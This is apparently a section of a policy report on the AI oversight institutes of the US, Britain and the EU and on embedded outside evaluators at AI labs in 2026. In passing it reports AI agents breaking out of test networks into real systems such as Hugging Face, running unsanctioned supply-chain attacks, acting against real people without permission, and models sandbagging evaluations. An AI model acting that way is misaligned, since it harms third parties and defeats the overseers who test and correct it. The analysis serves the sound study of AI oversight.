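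## What state are the government AI institutes in after three years?

The two best-known government AI institutes, the American and the British, have few of the features that seem to have kept older regulators vigilant. Their governments set them up in November 2023 without passing a law, and neither can order a company to do anything. The European Union's AI Office does have legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, but the strongest of them date only from August 2026. The table shows how the three bodies stood in December 2026.

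| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Ministers' decision | European Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, order changes and seek fines |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
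| Staff | Small, after departures | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it for models on the EU market |
| Publishing | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing | Guidelines and a code of practice |

### Three names in three years

The US Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

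President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. So the body that tested companies' products also had to defend those companies, a duty much like the promotional one that Congress took from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", but little else about it seems to have changed.

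The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who described the appointment as interim from the start, which makes his exit look less like a crisis. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but the permanent post was still vacant in November.

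By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not answer a reporter's specific questions about the centre. There may have been nobody senior to approve reports, officials may have wanted to keep findings about hacking and biological weapons secret, or somebody may have told the staff to stay quiet. Whatever the reason, the halt is a loss of vigilance, because a testing body with no legal powers influences companies mainly through what it publishes.

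Even the earlier reports did little to test whether the centre would publish findings that American AI companies disliked. Its critical evaluation in September 2025, for example, covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so American companies had no reason to mind.

### CAISSI and the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The Associated Press reported that some critics worried officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

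It needs more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year, its whole budget would pay for forty of them and leave nothing for computers. In 2018 the OCC had nearly forty examiners for each large bank.

The argument for closeness also has some historical support. Adams's railway board in Massachusetts got results because the legislature listened to it. But Adams published his findings, so anyone could see when legislators ignored them. CAISSI has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing, so outsiders can't tell whether the president's staff are following its advice, ignoring it or rewriting it.

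The rules for testing are secret too. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models before release. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later. In early November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

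Some test questions are worth keeping secret because a company could train a model to pass them and a criminal could learn from them. Those risks don't justify hiding what companies have agreed to, who runs the tests, or what happens when a model does badly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its inspection manual but withholds details of plant security.

The secrecy matters more because the government has shown it can act forcefully without CAISI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another model. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as licensing in practice. If so, the United States has a licensing system with standards that outsiders cannot read, and the centre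 meant to supply the technical evidence has no permanent head.

### The British institute's narrower remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers test their own models to no common standard, and that only governments hold the secret knowledge needed to test for national security threats. It promised "publicly accountable evaluations". The institute was not meant to be a regulator.

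Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute, founded under the Conservatives, the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and ministers said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also began a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AI Now (2025), an American research group critical of the technology industry, saw the government shifting its attention to military and intelligence uses of AI, which carry serious risks. The institute described its new remit as clearer and more focused.

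The AI Security Institute's work has changed less than its new name suggests. Ten days after the renaming, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that ministers had to consider dangers from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has continued to list research on whether models behave as intended, whether people could keep control of a model that did not, and how AI might influence people's views. Dropping the work on bias was still a loss, because bias already affects people who apply for jobs or loans.

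### Access by invitation

AISI tests models before release because companies let it. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that it had pre-release access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. His list included three of the most important developers, but not Meta or the Chinese companies.

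A company could withdraw this access at any time, and perhaps Washington could too. In October the government announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that AISI was testing the newest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that American officials had some say in it. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, a cross-party committee of MPs had already warned that American restrictions on advanced models showed Britain could lose access to critical technology even from an ally.

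The institute also recruits from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Governments have few other places to find people who understand these models. Nuclear regulators had the same difficulty, and the NRC's trouble at Davis-Besse arose because its inspectors knew too little. A ban on industry recruits would therefore probably do more harm than good.

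Leung's other job is more worrying, because she was the prime minister's adviser on AI while she was building up the institute's testing. Narayan thanked her for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her stepping back to personal circumstances. She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a government taskforce on AI.

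### What AISI has published

AISI has a fairly good record by the definition of vigilance used for older regulators. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people then install. In April the institute had also published tests showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, which interested other governments, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

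AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the AI agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gives the models it tests access to the open internet and switches off some of their safety filters to see what they can do. On 1 October, the institute described the security changes it had made since the incident and those it had not finished.

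This accident resembles the FAA's problem over the Potomac, where the agency ran a hazardous operation of its own while checking others. AISI investigated itself and published the result, which is better than concealing it. An outside investigator would be preferable, because AISI decided how much of its own failure to describe.

Its general reporting has been slower. The institute published its first public overview of AI capabilities in December 2025, after two years of testing (UK government, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Outsiders can't tell what share of its findings it publishes or how often companies ask it to leave something out. A list of every model tested, with a reason wherever the results are secret, would help them estimate the share.

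On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors gave their most prominent warning so far in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

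Burnham, the prime minister, read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published all of it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the exchange in full. Burnham added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own, and the directors were more guarded.

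This is about as much influence as an advisory body can hope for. It is a weak test of independence, though, because everyone involved wanted the warning. Burnham was about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, with AI at the top of his agenda. He also told the MPs that people in the AI companies, including some he had spoken to at Anthropic, were becoming worried and thought intervention necessary. The GPT-6 Astra report is better evidence of vigilance than the letter, since it named one company's product and the company gained nothing from it. A report that embarrassed the government would be harder to publish than either.

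### A new home and no statute

Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, soon after he became prime minister, and moved AISI from there to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government (the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the transfers). Within the Cabinet Office, the institute belongs to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November.

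AISI now sits alongside an AI Taskforce that is supposed to "unlock growth and prosperity", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Narayan, the minister who leads the taskforce, also speaks for the government on AISI. This arrangement isn't as bad as the old Atomic Energy Commission's, because AISI's own staff have no duty to promote anything and issue no licences. But the minister still faces the conflict between promotion and safety, and at the Minerals Management Service a double mandate did the most harm at the top of the agency.

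The move seems to support the view that being closer to the centre of government brings money. In October the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, without specifying a period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, the sum would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60 per cent. The move probably wasn't the only cause, because the same package paid for cyber defence, biosecurity and chip design, and the summer's incidents with AI agents had alarmed ministers everywhere. The British example is also poor support for the American arrangement, because AISI's move was officially announced and the institute has kept publishing, while CAISI's staff moved closer to the president informally and have published nothing.

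In July 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in September that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The delay may only reflect a disorganised summer, since the institute was changing departments. But no statute requires AISI to report to Parliament, or requires ministers to reply to its findings, whereas the American transportation secretary must reply to the NTSB.

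It is unclear whether AISI will get a statute. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict licensing of AI developers, points out that the government promised to make AISI a statutory body in its response to the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers have since become vaguer, and none of their later statements commits the government to giving AISI legal powers. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July he said that legislation could eventually follow. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would look at rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses through a cybersecurity bill already under way. Burnham's principles for the G20 include independent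 checks on developers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, would rather create a separate regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. It praised AISI's technical ability but found it cut off from anyone who could act on its results, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The NTSB's history supports separating testing from regulation in this way. But the NTSB works because the FAA receives its recommendations, and Britain has no AI regulator to receive AISI's.

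A law would also have to define what the institute tests. A model that is harmless when answering questions may behave very differently when it has passwords, software tools and permission to act. A rule covering only the basic model could fail as the Changed Product Rule did with the 737 MAX.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office inside its technology directorate in early 2024. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law that summer, gives the Commission sole authority over general-purpose models, and the office does this work for the Commission. Of the three bodies, Bernstein's theory of regulators clearly applies only to the AI Office.

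Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Most of the big American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

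For the first year the office could only advise and persuade. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and as a last resort restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

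The office has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them. The Commission opened its first formal case under a related law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, against the social network X, and issued its first fine two years later. If investigations of AI models take as long, the first fine would come in the second half of 2028, when the model would be several generations out of date. Demands for information are quicker, but companies' replies usually contain trade secrets, so the public may learn little from them.

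The office has also had two jobs since its first day. It enforces the Act, and it promotes European AI by supporting research and encouraging companies to adopt the technology. European governments have said they worry about falling behind the United States and China, so the promotional job has strong political support. Most agencies that both regulated and promoted an industry eventually lost one of the two jobs, usually after a disaster.

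Governments also cooperate through an international network of AI institutes. They agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form it, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France. They share testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no powers over companies or its own members. Britain planned to publish its best practice for evaluating models at the institutes' meeting in July 2026. In April, the British government also spoke of working with other "middle powers" on AI security, a sign that it did not want to rely on the United States alone.

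### Capture, drift, politics or growing pains

None of the changes since 2023 is good evidence of capture, although some of the conditions for it exist. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as the railways once did for the ICC. A company might do this because it expects lenient testing, or because it wants one credible federal tester instead of fifty state ones. Huntington could cite freight rates that favoured the railways as evidence of capture, but nobody has yet identified a test result that CAISI softened for OpenAI.

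At AISI the risk is clearest in how the institute gets access to models. A company can offer or withhold each new one, so it has a reward to give every few months, and the bargaining model set out earlier depends on this kind of repeated dealing. But leniency from AISI is not worth much, because the institute can't stop a release. That will change if prime ministers keep acting on its warnings, because more influence means a higher v in the bargaining model, and a company will then care more about what AISI writes. The GPT-6 Astra report suggests that the institute has so far been willing to annoy a company it depends on.

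The new British biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from AISI, will depend on companies more directly. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The credits presumably cost the companies much less than their face value.

Mission drift is easier to show. Britain's AISI dropped some subjects in 2025 and took on more work with the military, and CAISI's predecessor acquired a duty to defend American companies abroad. The American change was larger because it altered whose interests the body serves. Both changes followed elections and did not come from staff gradually losing sight of their purpose.

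Political control explains most of what has happened to CAISSI. The administration changed its name twice, fired one director, kept its testing framework secret and brought its staff closer to the White House. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removal protection did not affect the centre, because its director never had that protection. Burnham's reorganisation of AISI was also an exercise of political control, though so far a benign one. But he could move the institute without a vote in Parliament, and a successor could close it just as easily. The American agencies that lacked a statute had the same weakness.

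Some of the institutes' troubles are normal for a new organisation. While growing, AISI has changed its directors and its department, mislaid a parliamentary request and lost control of an experiment. CAISI's succession of temporary heads might also have counted as normal if it had ended by the autumn. The administration has not given a reason for the April dismissal, and knowing it would help settle whether the cause was politics or a bungled appointment. It would also be useful to know where departing staff from both institutes go, since a pattern of lenient testers moving to the companies they tested would be the first real sign of capture.

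The life-cycle theory fits these bodies only in part. Two of its main complaints, rigid rules and biased decisions, barely apply to AISI and CAISI, which have no rules that could become outdated and don't issue licences or set prices. Its account of dependence does apply, because an agency without legal powers needs allies even more than a regulator does. Bernstein thought that agencies go quiet when the public stops paying attention, but CAISI stopped publishing two years after it was founded, during a year of alarming incidents and growing public anxiety about AI.

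## What does the record predict for AI oversight, and where does the comparison fail?

The history of older regulators is fairly good evidence of what would happen to an AI oversight body without a statute, and of what would happen if AI companies paid the people who check them. It is poor evidence of whether testers who work alongside a company would gradually adopt its outlook.

### Predictions to the end of 2031

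The table applies ten mechanisms of decay to AI oversight, which now includes private evaluators as well as government bodies. In the last column, "data" marks predictions based on comparisons of many agencies, officials or inspections, and "analogy" marks predictions based on a few cases. If a prediction is right, its sign should appear within about five years.

| Mechanism | What drives it | Does AI oversight fit? | Prediction | Sign | Basis |
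|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | No statute | Yes for CAISSI and AISI | A two in five chance that at least one closes | One of them loses its name, department and functions together | Data |
| Political redirection | Leaders whom a government can replace | Yes for CAISSI and AISI | Testing priorities change after elections | Subjects vanish within a year of a new government | Data |
| Company-paid checking | The company picks and pays the auditor | Yes for most private auditors | Auditors rarely report failure | Nearly every published audit is favourable | Data |
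| Familiarity | The same people return to the same site | Yes, with few companies and few assessors | Returning teams find less than new ones | A new team finds a serious problem that the usual team missed | Data, from short inspections |
| Jobs as rewards | Testers move to firms that gain from leniency | Partly, since most testers cannot stop a release | Bias appears once findings can delay a release | Testers who joined a company had reported fewer problems with its models | Data, with conflicting results |
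| Fear of complaints | Only the firm objects to mistakes | Partly, since campaigners also watch | Testers soften findings that a company disputes | Leaked drafts are harsher than published reports | Data, from electricity regulators |
| Reliance on company information | The firm knows far more than its overseer | Yes | Testers miss problems that company records show | An inquiry finds the warning signs in company files | Analogy |
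| Two duties | One body promotes and oversees an industry | Yes for the EU's AI Office | Promotion wins when the duties conflict | The office drops a case and cites competitiveness | Analogy |
| Slow rules | Long procedures and rich opponents | Yes for the AI Office | Rules describe an earlier kind of model | The EU's 10²⁵ threshold still stands in 2031 | Data, with conflicting results |
| Fading attention | Years without a visible accident | Not at present | Budgets shrink after a quiet spell | Staff numbers fall while companies release more models | Analogy |

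Familiarity, fading attention and a pattern of hiring take some years to develop. The other seven mechanisms could affect an oversight body in its first year, so most of these predictions do not depend on the body's age.

The estimate for closure uses Lewis's count of American agencies, which closed at a rate of 3.8 per hundred agency-years. Agencies without a statute were about twice as likely to close in a given year as those with one. If each kind accounted for half of the agency-years, about 5 per cent of agencies without a statute closed each year. At that rate, an institute would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five more years (0.95 to the fifth power), and CAISI and AISI would have a 60 per cent chance of both lasting. The estimate is rough, because British ministers may behave differently from American presidents, and both institutes are at an age when Carpenter and Lewis found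 the risk fairly high.

The prediction about jobs is less certain because the evidence on patent examiners and SEC lawyers conflicts. AI testers look more like the patent examiners, since their most likely next employers include the companies whose models they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff. It cites research warning of an ideological "monoculture" in which both groups share friends and ideas about risk. If that is right, rotating assessors will help less than rotating restaurant inspectors did, because each new assessor will have much the same outlook as the last.

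### Embedded assessors and resident examiners

The main institution that AI companies borrowed from older industries in 2026 was the resident examiner. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's passage and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors.

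Assessors are useful inside AI companies because they can examine models during development. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems bypassed network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

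In October, six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began working in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

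OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to check whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
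- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

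Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and workspace and must approve each member of the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The table compares the new arrangements with bank supervision.

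| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Choice of staff | The agency | OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
| Route for a dispute | Private letter, then agreement, then public order | At OpenAI, executives and then a board committee |
| Power to halt | Yes, through the agency | None |
| Findings | Secret | Public, with redactions |

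The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than his pledge.

Two of OpenAI's limits on publication could matter a great deal. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, where Apollo expects some of the most serious risks. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants hear safety complaints directly from workers, and a rule like Apollo's would keep many of those complaints out of a report.

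Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that the comparison with banks leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate in steps from a question to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose paying assessors from a pooled fund and giving them a written escalation route, with deadlines, from a named manager to the board and then to an independent body. Under their proposal, an outsider could halt large training runs, the release of very capable models, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.

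They are right about pay, but the problem is the company's control over the money. The fees that savings banks paid the Office of Thrift Supervision were compulsory, but a bank could take them to another regulator. Transluce avoids that problem by taking no money. It still depends on OpenAI for access, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI will decide how much to show Transluce after reading the first report. In the bargaining model set out earlier, that access is a reward the company can credibly promise and can withhold without breaking any agreement.

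The argument about the power to halt is weaker. As Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves point out, Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but they never used their strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The NRC also had the power to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NTSB has kept its reputation without the power to order anyone to act. Embedded assessors resemble accident investigators more than bank examiners, because their influence comes mainly from publishing.

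METR has already shown how an outside reviewer can tell the public when a company's public claim is less precise than its private report. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A bank examiner who found such a gap could not have told the public. But Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public still got METR's verdict without the evidence.

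Redactions are therefore worth tracking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. If later reports cannot include that statement, the assessors' position relative to the companies is weakening.

Embedded assessors lack the NTSB's legal independence and its right to a written answer to its recommendations. AI companies could immediately grant them that right by promising to reply publicly to every recommendation within 90 days.

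Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, also objected that METR has too few people and is too close to the companies. METR discloses that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In 2018 the OCC had about 36 examiners for each large bank, compared with six METR staff at Anthropic. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because bank examiners also check thousands of routine transactions, but six people will have to choose carefully what to look at.

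### The auditors in the White House accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors, so the companies will pick their auditors before anyone has set the minimum that an auditor should expect to find.

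The accord may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling it. The accord could matter more at the other companies, especially SpaceX and Nvidia, which took no part in METR's spring exercise.

Letting companies choose and pay their auditors has a bad record beyond Gujarat's pollution audits. Kalkar and colleagues cite the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Nothing published about the accord so far commits it to the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund.

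Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, just as American law already bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture would be a test of that rule, because it is setting up an evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic.

### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

An independent verification organisation is a private body licensed by the government to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. American states have begun to write the idea into law, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risks by financially independent auditors. California will license verifiers but will not require developers to use them. Connecticut is trying out up to five verifiers, and a company that passes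 their checks can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits.

Two federal proposals would go further and require checks twice a year. One would have the body now called CAISSI license most verifiers, and the other would give the job to its parent, the Commerce Department. This would make private verifiers depend on an office that has no permanent head and has stopped publishing. Verifiers might lose their licences if they annoyed the White House, and would be little use as a check if they were too eager to please it. State licensing spreads that risk, but it also lets companies look for the most lenient state unless the audit is compulsory, as it is in Illinois.

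Kalkar and colleagues support verification but think current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks at a few developers. Hospitals, employers and schools also need to know whether a system works where they use it. A verifier's finding should therefore cover one version of a system in one setting, and lapse when either changes. They also warn that nobody has yet established standards for evaluators' competence or for the validity of their methods. A licence could therefore give official approval to an untested method.

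A draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress would reportedly allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. This high threshold makes it harder for officials to misuse their power, but it also resembles the demand for proof of danger that kept the Davis-Besse nuclear plant running.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that companies would not choose their own. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for central assignment. The proposal's weak point is that participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out.

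Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory and have a separate administrator manage the money, including a reserve for repeat tests that neither the company nor the first evaluator could veto. They compare this with Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta gave the board's trust $130 million for the first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

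The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would also be federal. A president who controlled it could influence which auditor each company got, and favoritism in those assignments would be much harder to spot than a lenient ruling.

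### Private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing a central regulator with several private ones. The government would authorise them and check their work. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

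Ball's case against a central regulator goes beyond the usual worry that AI companies would capture it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media firms all stand to lose business to AI, and they could press a single regulator to hold AI back. The ICC is a good precedent, since the railways used it to restrain lorries. Ball also argues that governments adopt new technology slowly and underfund even popular programmes, such as the enforcement of export controls on AI chips.

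This is a stronger argument against a regulator with power over every use of AI than against one that only tests the most capable models, because a lawyers' association would have little reason to lobby a nuclear-style safety office.

The main difficulty with Ball's scheme is competition between private regulators. Washington Mutual could choose its supervisor and issuers of mortgage securities could choose their rating agency, and in both cases the market rewarded leniency. Ball expects a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against one, so the scheme depends on how well the government supervises the private bodies. That requires a public agency with expertise, money and independence, which Ball doubts the government can maintain. The scheme would also block lawsuits that are one of the few outside checks on companies today.

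### Where the comparison fails

Analogies with older technologies can be useful even when the technologies differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use the analogy to warn about what would not work, which does not require the two fields to be closely alike. Differences between AI and banking therefore matter more for copying bank supervision than for avoiding its mistakes.

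Speed is the most important difference. The agencies in the record aged over decades, while Ball estimated that an AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. The EPA took an average of five and a half years to make a rule. At that pace, an AI regulator could have outdated rules in its first decade even if it lost none of its zeal, so its age would be a poor guide to its condition.

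Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two is meant to show whether unresolved questions about one model are piling up when work on the next begins. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own engineers, who had full access, noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July.

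*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) instead proposes controls that tighten automatically, as bank capital rules do. Each model gets a risk score of C × A × R, where C is the computation used to train it, and A and R rate its autonomy and its reach from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, would score 8 × 10²⁴. If the company then connected the model to more of its systems and the reach rose to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold without further training. The EU's threshold, which counts only training computation, would miss that change. But the company would supply much of the information behind the score, and a score can miss serious risk, as capital measures did at Silicon Valley Bank, whose capital looked healthy until the week it failed.

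Aviation safety also improved because accidents were visible and somebody investigated them. AI had few such accidents until 2026, when agents from several companies broke into real systems. Overseers can learn from these cases, but outsiders know about most of them only because companies disclosed them, and no equivalent of the NTSB examines the evidence. A worse problem is that some AI failures may be impossible to reverse. The NRC's critics could point to Three Mile Island, and Congress reformed bank supervision after the savings and loan crisis, but a body that needs a disaster to renew its vigilance is a poor safeguard if the first disaster is very large.

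Mehta cites evidence that advanced AI models can deliberately perform worse on evaluations they recognise. Aircraft and reactors cannot do this, although the people who build them can mislead inspectors. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about an aircraft or a reactor.

Automated testing, by contrast, could weaken one of the mechanisms in the table. The regulators Agrell and Gautier describe relied on companies' studies because doing their own cost too much, so cheaper testing removes part of the reason for that reliance. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for similar cases. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly twelve years of full-time work. But the transcripts belonged to Anthropic, and an outsider with the same software would still have needed permission to read them. Testers who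 use a company's model to examine that company's models or another's would also depend on the company in a new way.

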